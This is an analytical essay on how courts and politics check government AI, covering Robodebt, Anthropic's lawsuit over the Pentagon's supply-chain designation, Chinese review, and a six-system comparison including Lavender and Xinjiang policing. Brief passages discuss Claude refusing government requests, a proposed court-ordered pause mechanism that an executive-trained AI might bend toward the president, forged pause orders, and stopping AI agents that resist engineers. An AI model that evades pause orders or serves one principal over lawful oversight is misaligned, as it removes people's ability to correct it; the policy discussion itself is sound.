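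### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme began with a pilot in 2015 and went national in 2016. To find people who had hidden earnings while claiming benefits, it spread each person's yearly income evenly over 26 fortnights. Suppose a woman earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and correctly claimed benefits for the other half. The software would calculate that she had earned A$1,000 in every fortnight, including those in which she reported nothing. Unless she could find old payslips to prove otherwise, the government would say she owed it money.

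Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that the law did not allow this. Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard benefit appeals, ruled in March 2017 that averaging could not prove a debt. The government complied in that case without appealing and carried on with the others. Rulings at Carney's level were neither published nor binding on later cases. The ombudsman's report in April 2017 recommended improvements but did not call the scheme unlawful. A royal commission later found that officials had misled the ombudsman.

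In February 2019 a nurse named Madeleine Masterton sued in the Federal Court with the help of Victoria Legal Aid. The government recalculated her debt as zero, which left little for the court to decide. Her lawyers filed another case that June, for Deanna Amato. On November 19 the government announced that it would stop relying on averaging alone, and eight days later it conceded in court that Amato's debt was unlawful. A class action then established that the government had claimed about A$1.76 billion from roughly 433,000 people. The next government set up a royal commission, which called the scheme "crude and cruel" in 2023.

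| | SyRI | Dutch childcare benefits | Robodebt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the harm | 2014, when the law took effect | 2014, in the Eindhoven case; earlier for some parents | 2015 |
| Early official warning | Data protection authority, before the law passed | Ombudsman, August 2017 | Government lawyers, 2014 |
| Court ruling that mattered | February 2020 | October 2019 | November 2019 |
| People affected | No reliable count | More than 40,000 parents | About 433,000 |
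| Who forced the change | Civil rights groups, through a court | Parents, the ombudsman, reporters and members of parliament | Legal aid lawyers, through a court, after years of complaints and press reports |

Amato's case took less than six months, so the court was fairly quick. Most of the delay came earlier, while officials ignored Carney and avoided a binding ruling. If the scheme had reached new people at a steady rate, more than 250,000 of them would have received their debts after Carney's first decision.

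These lawsuits were also easier than some AI cases would be. Robodebt made the same mistake in every case, and a lawyer could explain it in a paragraph. A more capable system that weighed each person's circumstances might make many different mistakes, so a win for one person would do less to settle the others' cases.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic, a supplier, brought the most important lawsuit about a government's use of frontier AI. US defense and intelligence agencies have used its Claude models since 2024, under terms that forbade lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In the fall of 2025 the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, asked the company to allow "all lawful uses" instead.

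Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept the two on autonomous warfare and surveillance. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained to the department that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably and that existing law had not anticipated what AI could do in surveillance.

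On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. Otherwise he would declare it a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the limits. These threats conflicted, since the first implied that Claude was too dangerous to use and the second that the government needed it.

Anthropic refused. On February 27 President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology. About an hour later Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company, even business unrelated to the military. The formal designations followed on March 3 under two laws. On March 4 Emil Michael, the official who had written the four-page memo justifying them, emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a contract.

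Anthropic's case was split between two courts because it involved two laws. The older law concerns the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a military system, and Anthropic challenged its designation under that law before Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco. The newer law, from 2018, covers "any person" who may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. Congress requires challenges under it to go straight to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington.

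Anthropic filed both cases on March 9. On March 26 Lin issued a preliminary injunction that suspended Trump's and Hegseth's orders and the designation under the older law, but left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier. On April 8 the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation but agreed to hear the case quickly. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage the military's AI supply during a war.

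Lin gave her final ruling on August 27. She found that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for criticizing it in public, and had punished the company without first giving it a hearing. Michael's memo had cited Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as a reason for the higher risk. He had also warned that the company might switch Claude off during a military operation. But nobody disputed Anthropic's evidence that it cannot alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has it, and the government argued instead that a future version might contain something harmful. Lin threw out the designation but rejected Anthropic's separate argument that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers.

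In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit ruled two to one for the Pentagon on September 25. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Anthropic trains Claude to refuse certain tasks and that Claude had refused some requests from government users. Anthropic and the Pentagon had also disagreed about whether their contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas operation. The majority held that training a model to refuse counts as "manipulating" it, however good the company's intentions. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought Congress had been worried about saboteurs. According to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, she did not think Congress meant an American company that openly builds safety limits into its product.

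Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case on October 13, and the administration opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Morse thinks the court will probably agree to a rehearing because it has reversed panel rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). No decision had been reported as of early December. For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' defense work, while Lin's ruling protects Anthropic from the wider ban.

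### Did the courts check the Pentagon or defer to it?

The evidence that courts can check the government in time comes mostly from Judge Lin's case. She suspended a presidential order 17 days after Anthropic sued. The lawsuit also revealed documents that Anthropic had not seen, and the government changed its explanation for designating the company a supply chain risk once it had to defend that decision. Hegseth's ban on all business between Anthropic and military contractors had no basis in the law he used, and the government's later victory did not restore it. myMotherLode's *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* notes that the appeals ruling does not bar Anthropic's products across the whole government.

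But the Pentagon won the ruling it most needed, which let it exclude a supplier that would not accept its terms. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the appeals court asked only whether Hegseth's decision was reasonable, and read ambiguities in the law in the government's favor because national security was at stake. The Dutch Council of State also deferred to the government when it ruled on public benefits.

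The two American courts could both be right about the designations, since the laws define a supply-chain risk differently. Their disagreement about why the government acted is harder to reconcile. Lin found that it was punishing Anthropic's public criticism, while Katsas found that it was responding to the company's refusal of a contract term.

Lin and the majority also disagreed about procedure. Lin held that skipping the required steps might have affected the decision. Anthropic's petition, as quoted in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, says the majority excused the missing steps because they "would not have affected" what Hegseth did. That reasoning would excuse officials from required steps most easily when they have already made up their minds.

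The best argument for deference is that judges know little about running a war, and soldiers could die if their software refused to work. When the D.C. Circuit heard the case in May, Judge Neomi Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box," according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. That description is fair, but it applies to every leading model, and the government conceded before Lin that Claude was no riskier in this respect than its competitors. The black-box argument therefore does not explain why the Pentagon excluded only Anthropic.

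The courts have so far done more for a company's right to criticize the government than for public control of military AI. Neither court ruled on whether the military may let AI kill without human approval or conduct mass surveillance. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) reproduces a passage in which Katsas left it to the president and the secretary to weigh the risks.

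### Should a supplier be able to limit the government?

An AI company can be a useful check because it knows how its models fail and learns something about what the government wants to do with them. It also has the money and the standing to sue. Anthropic could easily prove that the Pentagon had blacklisted it, unlike the plaintiffs in *Clapper*, who could not prove that the government was watching them. Much of what the public knows about the negotiations over limits on the government's use of AI came out because Anthropic refused to sign and then sued.

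Suppliers that fear a designation may stop asking for limits. Seventeen former national security officials made this argument in October, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. They wrote that no company can promise to develop AI safely if "any safeguard DOD dislikes" may lead to a designation.

However, a supplier's limits constrain a government less than they appear to. The limits in Anthropic's Pentagon terms were purely contractual, and the company could not enforce them technically or see how the department used Claude, so it might never have learned of a violation. Hegseth also told Anthropic that he had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns.

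There is also a democratic objection, since nobody elected Amodei. Another company might refuse a government's request because it wants to please a foreign customer or help a political party. A company that could veto individual military operations would take some control of the military away from the government. Michael said Anthropic had offered in December to consider exceptions to its limits if the department called it in real time. He saw this as a demand for a role in operational decisions.

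It seems reasonable to distinguish a limit a company states openly before a sale from interference afterwards. The government can respond to an open limit by buying something else, but hidden interference could leave it with a system that fails in battle. The D.C. Circuit's reading of "manipulate" covers both. Congress could settle much of the argument by writing the two disputed limits into law. "All lawful uses" would then exclude them, whichever company supplied the model, and courts would have a rule to enforce.

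### What Chinese courts can review

Chinese courts enforce rules about AI, especially against companies. In 2019 a law professor, Guo Bing, sued a wildlife park in Hangzhou that had begun to require facial recognition from its season-ticket holders. The courts ordered the park to delete his facial data. In 2021 the Supreme People's Court issued rules limiting how businesses use facial recognition. In 2024 the Beijing Internet Court awarded a voice actor 250,000 yuan after companies sold an AI copy of her voice.

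Citizens have also been able to sue government agencies since 1990. A 2021 law requires the authorities to check that automated cameras meet technical standards and to make their locations public, so a driver could use it to challenge a fine from a hidden camera. *Rule by Law* (2008), edited by Tom Ginsburg and Tamir Moustafa, argues that authoritarian rulers often allow such lawsuits because they help discipline local officials. In McCubbins and Schwartz's terms, the lawsuits are fire alarms that alert the central government to violations by those officials.

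The same system keeps the most important decisions out of court. Chinese courts cannot hear administrative lawsuits about national defense or foreign affairs, and they cannot strike down national regulations. Citizens cannot bring these lawsuits against the Communist Party either, because it is not legally a government agency. Party committees supervise the courts, and in 2017 China's chief justice, Zhou Qiang, denounced judicial independence as a false Western idea. A Chinese court therefore could not have ended a national program like SyRI. A Chinese company that refused to let the army use its model for surveillance would have no realistic chance of getting an injunction.

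The Chinese Communist Party can correct a local abuse faster than a court would. In June 2022, officials in Zhengzhou turned the COVID-19 health codes of 1,317 bank customers red, apparently to stop them from traveling to protest about their frozen savings. A red code kept people off trains and out of public buildings. Within about ten days of an outcry online and in the national press, the party's disciplinary body announced punishments for five officials.

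No Dutch or Australian court was nearly as quick. But the correction depended on party leaders thinking local officials had gone too far. If those leaders had ordered the red codes themselves, the bank customers could not have taken them to court.

### When the system finishes before the hearing

Anthropic waited 17 days for its injunction, and that was a fast case. In that time, an AI system that takes one action a second would take about 1.5 million actions. The delay might not matter much if those actions were harmless or easy to undo, so the objection that AI acts too fast for the courts is strongest when a government uses AI to do something irreversible.

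Even a judge who acts within hours can be too late. On March 15, 2025, the Trump administration was deporting Venezuelans to El Salvador under a wartime law from 1798. Judge James Boasberg held an emergency hearing that day and told the government to turn the planes around. The planes continued, and more than 130 men deported under that law spent about four months in a Salvadoran prison. The administration argued that the order did not cover planes already outside the United States. The deportations did not involve advanced AI, but a government with AI agents could carry out many more such actions before any hearing.

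One option is to sue before the system starts. The Hague court rejected the legal basis for the whole SyRI program instead of examining its decisions one at a time, so the software's speed made no difference. Suing early works only if somebody knows about the system in advance, for example because agencies must publish a register of their AI or, as O'Keefe proposes, get approval from Congress first. Blocking a whole program has also become harder in the United States. In *Trump v. CASA* (2025), the Supreme Court held that judges generally cannot block a federal policy for everyone when only some people have sued, though class actions can still protect large groups.

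Software has one advantage for a court: an agency can switch off an AI system in all its offices at once, while an order to thousands of officials depends on each of them understanding and obeying it. If the agency has kept the records, it can also correct the system's past decisions together.

For that reason, governments should have to keep logs showing what each system did, to whom and on whose instructions. Logs can help people prove harm and identify others who deserve compensation, though they don't prevent the harm. The EU AI Act will require organizations that use high-risk systems to keep automatically generated logs for at least six months, unless other laws set a different period. Six months is too short, since in the Dutch benefits affair more than five years passed between the Eindhoven case and the ruling that helped the parents. Someone outside the agency should also keep a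 copy, because officials and AI agents may both have reasons to change the original.

A more ambitious response is to build government AI that obeys court orders automatically. A judge could send a digitally signed order to pause a particular system, and the system would check for such orders before each action. It would pause within seconds, without an official having to pass the order on.

Many court orders would need interpretation before an AI system could obey them automatically. From April to August 2026, one court's order kept Anthropic's designation under one law suspended, while another court left a designation under a different law in force. An AI system that managed Pentagon purchases would have had to work out what it could still buy. It might also have to decide whether an order on appeal was still binding. The executive would probably build the system and might train it to favor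 the president's answer. Automatic obedience would therefore work best for simple orders to pause a named system, with interpretation left to people.

A foreign government might also forge a judge's signature to pause a country's air defenses. For irreversible actions away from a battlefield, such as deporting someone or demolishing a house, a compulsory wait may be safer. The AI could prepare the case in seconds, but the government would have to notify the person and wait, say, three days before acting. This would sacrifice a little of the speed that made AI attractive, but give the person time to find a lawyer and a judge.

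## What do government AI systems in democracies and autocracies have in common?

A waiting period helps only people who know that a system has picked them out. Much of the software that governments already use on citizens doesn't notify them. A camera reads a license plate or a program scores a benefit claim, and the person finds out only if an official follows up.

In *From Democracies to Autocracies*, Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026) compared six government AI systems, four in democracies and two in autocracies. They found many of the same faults in both, although they had expected large differences. They concluded that regime type does not determine whether a government's AI will serve authoritarian ends.

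### How the comparison worked

Sania and colleagues chose AI systems for surveillance or predictive policing that operate under different kinds of government and have enough public documentation in English. They compared the systems across ten stages: original idea, public justification, purchase or partnership, design, connections to other systems, testing, launch, outside oversight, built-in safeguards and current state. They examined most of their sources in July and August 2025.

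At each stage they looked for choices that support six features of authoritarian practice. A democratic government can have any of these:

- coercive capacity, the executive's power to use or threaten force
- accountability erosion, the removal or weakening of oversight
- symbolic safeguards, which exist but which nobody meaningfully enforces
- information control, including invasive surveillance
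- anticipatory repression, meaning action against people before they do anything
- boundary control, the sorting of people into groups with fewer rights

| System | Where | Features found | Status in the study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flock Safety license-plate cameras | United States | Coercive capacity, accountability erosion, symbolic safeguards | Expanding |
| Police facial-recognition vans | United Kingdom | Coercive capacity, accountability erosion | Expanding |
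| Smart Check, a welfare-fraud model | Amsterdam | Boundary control | Dismantled |
| Lavender, which scores people as suspected militants | Israel, for use in Gaza | Coercive capacity, accountability erosion, symbolic safeguards, boundary control | Reportedly out of use |
| Integrated Joint Operations Platform, a policing system | Xinjiang, China | Coercive capacity, information control, anticipatory repression, boundary control | Expanding |
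| Sfera, a metro face-payment system | Moscow | Coercive capacity, accountability erosion, information control, anticipatory repression | Expanding |

### Twenty seconds per target

Lavender is the deadliest of the six. According to Human Rights Watch (2024), it starts with people whom the Israeli military already suspects of belonging to an armed group, finds patterns in the surveillance data about them, and searches the rest of Gaza's population for the same patterns. Everyone gets a score, and officers decide how high a score makes someone a target. A book by the head of the intelligence unit responsible suggests that repeatedly changing phones or addresses could raise a person's score, though many civilians do both in a war.

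Officially, a person then checks the result. The Israeli military told The Guardian that its analysts "must conduct independent examinations" to verify that each target meets the legal definition. But an excerpt from the original investigation in Longreads (2024) quotes a source who spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to make sure the target was a man. The army did not require officers to look at the raw intelligence.

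Lavender reportedly marked 37,000 people (UPI, 2024). Ynetnews reports that the army approved its wide use after a random sample suggested it was 90% accurate. If that rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake. Checking a target's sex would catch few of these errors, since a man marked by mistake would pass the check. Reviewing each name for half an hour would have taken 18,500 hours, or about five months for 20 analysts. The army could probably have found the analysts, but an intelligence officer told reporters that superiors were always demanding more targets.

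Anonymous sources supplied most of these details, and RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* cautions that outsiders cannot fully verify them without access to the military's systems. The IDF denies using AI to identify militants and calls Lavender a database. That denial is hard to accept because Human Rights Watch found a 2023 presentation in which the intelligence unit's head of AI described a machine-learning tool "for finding new terrorists." The evidence for the 20-second checks is weaker.

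American police have a less deadly version of the same problem. The company Flock Safety runs a national network of cameras that record passing vehicles, and officers must give a reason when they search it. Sania and colleagues cite investigations that found many of these reasons too vague to audit. In August 2026, Flock announced that police would also have to enter a case code, according to UA.News' *At least 10 US government and police agencies restrict Flock*. This will help only if somebody compares the codes with the searches, because an officer can enter the number of an unrelated case.

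Even well-meaning reviewers may stop checking a system that is right 90% of the time. Supervisors can test for this by planting cases they know are wrong, much as airports insert images of weapons into baggage scans to see whether screeners notice. If reviewers approve most of the planted cases, requiring human review is not protecting anyone.

### Police and spies outside the rules

Russia's law limiting the use of biometric data, such as faces and fingerprints, exempts intelligence, national security and law enforcement. Moscow introduced Sfera as a convenient way to pay for the metro. By 2022, police had used it to identify and detain 141 people for taking part in protests. Some past protesters in Moscow also reported that police arrested them before major holidays, when no protest had begun.

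Britain has no dedicated law on police facial recognition, only a patchwork of guidance. Thirteen police forces use vans that scan the faces of people walking past. Researchers at the University of Essex found that officers running the vans had wide discretion over what counted as proportionate use, and that procedures varied between deployments. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had used the technology unlawfully, partly because officers had too much freedom to decide whom to look for and where. The force changed its policies and later resumed using it.

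The authorities in Xinjiang did not need a loophole to combine medical, biometric, location and utility records with camera data in their policing platform. Some of the cameras run software designed to recognize Uyghurs, the region's largest Muslim minority. Officials can also record residents' donations to mosques. The data collection software is sophisticated, but Sania and colleagues found that simple rules, not machine learning, determined whom the authorities detained.

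### One switch or thousands

The Xinjiang and Moscow systems are the most centralized of the six. Few people have the power to block or restrict them, and those people generally want them to continue. The government could shut down either system immediately with a single order, but nobody outside the government can give that order.

Flock's network has the opposite problem. Police departments, businesses and homeowners' associations each control their own cameras, and private owners face weaker rules than the police. A state may forbid its police to share data with federal immigration agents, but officers can get around the ban through informal favors. NPR's *Some cities are ditching license plate readers over immigration surveillance concerns* (2026) reports that many city officials learned only afterwards how widely they had been sharing data, and that the US Border Patrol had searched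 it. With so many organizations involved, each can plausibly say that another was responsible.

Sania and colleagues argue that this makes such a network hard to dismantle, but events since they collected their data suggest they were only partly right. NPR counted at least 30 places that had dropped or switched off Flock's cameras between the start of 2025 and February 2026. Jalopnik's *The Number Of Cities That Have Dropped Flock Camera Contracts* cites a count of 149 cities and counties that canceled, rejected or deactivated them in the first eight months of 2026, more than half in August. Florida banned license-plate readers on state highways, and Texas suspended state funding for Flock.

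Critics of a decentralized system can get it cancelled in thousands of places, one at a time, without first persuading Congress or a governor. But Flock has contracts with more than 5,000 law enforcement agencies, so most of its network remains. Cancelling a town's contract also doesn't remove the cameras its residents pass in the next town. And not every cancellation is motivated by privacy, since Oberlin, Ohio, reportedly left because the price had gone up.

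Even a town that votes to stop using Flock's cameras may have trouble doing so, because Flock owns them. Elected officials in Dayton, Minnesota, and Henrico County, Virginia, had made a clear decision to stop, yet someone still had to take the cameras down. Dayton's police removed theirs, but at least one was running again after the city had told Flock to stop work, according to Jalopnik's *Flock Won't Take No For An Answer*. Henrico County sent its own crews to remove more than 120, according to TechRadar's *Work crews remove 120 defunct Flock cameras in US county*.

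### Why Amsterdam gave up on its model

Amsterdam began designing Smart Check in 2019 to pick out welfare applications that deserved a closer look. It was supposed to be a fair alternative to the Dutch welfare software whose failures had ended up in court. It used 15 facts about each applicant, such as assets and earlier benefits, but not nationality, age or gender. The city trained it on about 3,400 past investigations.

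In the first test, the model wrongly flagged people with non-Western nationalities almost twice as often as people with Western ones. The data scientists then changed how much each group's past cases counted in the training data, and most of that gap disappeared. In the summer of 2023 the city tried the corrected model on real applications. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, the model was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch citizens, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. It also led to more investigations, although it was meant to reduce them, and was hardly better than caseworkers at choosing which cases to investigate.

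The project's staff wanted about another year to work on the model, but Rutger Groot Wassink, the elected city government's head of social affairs, stopped the project that November. He later told the city council that he would have found a biased algorithm very difficult to justify and that other parties would have been right to criticize him, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

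Groot Wassink's explanation is better evidence about democratic institutions than the bias tests alone, because the test results would have mattered much less to an official who faced no opposition. The press may have helped too. Reporters had requested the project's records in January 2023, so the city knew that outsiders would see how the model performed. But the reporters did not publish their analysis until 2025, long after the decision.

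Other parts of the process worked badly. In March 2022, a council of benefit recipients and their advocates asked the city to drop the project, but the city carried on. Members of the elected city council heard about the pilot only in the month it was due to start. The national Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry lists the model as out of use but still includes the claim that it treats groups more equally than caseworkers do, a claim the pilot contradicted. The city also went back to caseworkers whose decisions its own tests had found to be biased.

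### Does regime type matter after all?

The study's results differ more by regime type than its conclusion suggests. Information control and anticipatory repression appear only in Xinjiang and Moscow. Symbolic safeguards appear only in the American and Israeli systems, probably because a government has to promise a safeguard before its officials can ignore it. The study does not list accountability erosion for Xinjiang either, presumably because there was little accountability to erode. Because an autocracy may never make the rules that a democracy breaks, this way of counting can make the democracy look worse.

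The categories also don't measure severity. "Boundary control" covers both the mass detention of Uyghurs and a pilot that a Dutch city canceled after it had processed about 1,600 applications. Sania and colleagues acknowledge that the systems differ greatly in scale and purpose, and they compare only whether a feature is present.

A more basic limitation is that they looked for features that enable authoritarian practices and left those that counteract them to later research. Their comparison therefore can't show how well each system is kept in check. It leaves out restraints such as the British court ruling, the votes against Flock and Groot Wassink's fear of the opposition.

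Missing information also makes the comparison harder. Details about oversight and safeguards were scarcest for Xinjiang, Moscow and Lavender, so a feature missing from the table may exist but be undocumented. Lavender's case suggests that military secrecy can hide as much as an autocracy does. Companies keep secrets too. Investigators exposed the technical details of the Xinjiang platform, so these are better known than the details of Flock's platform.

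Six cases chosen partly for their documentation also can't show how common these faults are. Even a random sample of four systems from democracies would prove little. If only half of all such systems had a particular fault, about one in 16 such samples would still consist entirely of systems with that fault.

The study shows that democracies also build such systems and that their safeguards do not reliably work. Lavender alone would be enough to show this. The study does not show that the faults are equally common, equally harmful or equally hard to correct under both kinds of government. The democracies seem better at correcting them. The only system that officials formally dismantled was Amsterdam's, and hundreds of American communities have since had a real choice about Flock. International pressure may have helped end the use of Lavender, though nobody has confirmed that its use ended.

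### Red codes in Henan

Citizens sometimes force corrections in autocracies too. Bank customers in Zhengzhou, China, did so after officials turned their COVID-19 health codes red.

*Protesters in China accuse city officials of abusing its COVID passport app* (Chang and Luo, 2022) reported that some customers arrived for a protest planned for June 13, 2022, with green health codes that turned red when they scanned in at the main railway station. Complaints spread online the same day. Two days later, the Chinese outlet Caixin criticized the practice in *Red Flag in Henan's Bogus Red Health Codes* (2022), and on June 17 the city's disciplinary authorities opened an investigation.

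Two of the five officials punished on June 22 had ordered the red codes "without authorization" and told the other three to carry out the decision, according to Sixth Tone's *Zhengzhou Officials Punished Over Red Health Code Saga*. A data company had made the change. At least one person lost a job.

The correction was fast but incomplete, and some depositors' codes turned red again in early July. The authorities blamed a "switch of systems", according to Global Times' *Authority in C.China Henan cites 'switch of systems'*. Sixth Tone's *Henan Bank Depositors Continue to Worry About Red Health Code* (2022) reports that many codes turned green as soon as their owners called a city hotline, which made people more suspicious. On July 10, men in plain clothes beat depositors who were protesting outside a branch of the central bank in Zhengzhou. The authorities then began to repay the smaller accounts.

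Public anger worked here partly because the victims could see what had happened to them, as people could under the zero-COVID lockdowns, and they compared their experiences on a messaging app. The anger also suited the national government, which needed people to trust the codes during a pandemic and could blame a few city officials.

The same ruling party ran the policing platform in Xinjiang, where nothing similar happened. Residents could not easily find out how the platform classified them or complain together if they did, and the national leadership supported the crackdown. Two systems under one regime had very different outcomes, which supports Sania and colleagues' view that the label "autocracy" only partly explains the outcome. But both outcomes depended on what the leadership wanted.

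### What carries over to more capable AI

None of these systems escaped anyone's control. People set Lavender's threshold, chose which codes to turn red and decided whom to detain in Xinjiang. As +972 Magazine's *Why human agency is still central to Israel's AI-powered warfare* points out, a chain of command directed the Israeli tools. The six systems therefore provide evidence about state control and public control, but almost none about whether engineers could stop an AI agent that resisted them.

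These systems show that a government can do enormous harm with crude software, and better AI could make the harm worse. For example, someone has to review the output of thousands of cameras, and a capable model could replace human reviewers, who may get tired or ask questions. The same model could also read every reason officers have entered for a Flock search and flag the suspicious ones, if someone with authority wanted to check.

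Human review will probably remain weak as AI improves, and it may get weaker. If a system is wrong in one case out of ten, a reviewer who checks 100 cases a day will encounter about ten errors daily. If it is wrong in one case out of 1,000, the reviewer will encounter one about every ten working days, and may have stopped looking for errors by then. The remaining errors may also be harder to spot because the system gives better explanations for them.

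Amsterdam's experience also suggests that testing a model before launch is not enough. The city could inspect all 15 facts its model used and corrected a bias it had measured, but it found a different bias when it used the model on real applicants. A frontier model that read whole case files would be much harder to understand. Officials could still compare its error rates for different groups, as Amsterdam did, but they would have to keep doing so after launch.

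Governments may not be able to drop AI systems this easily once they no longer have staff who can do the work. Police chiefs could turn off Flock's cameras, and a Colorado sheriff dropped them, saying his officers could catch criminals without them. Amsterdam could abandon Smart Check because its caseworkers were still there to take over. A city that had laid off its caseworkers years earlier would have had to keep using the faulty model while it hired and trained replacements.
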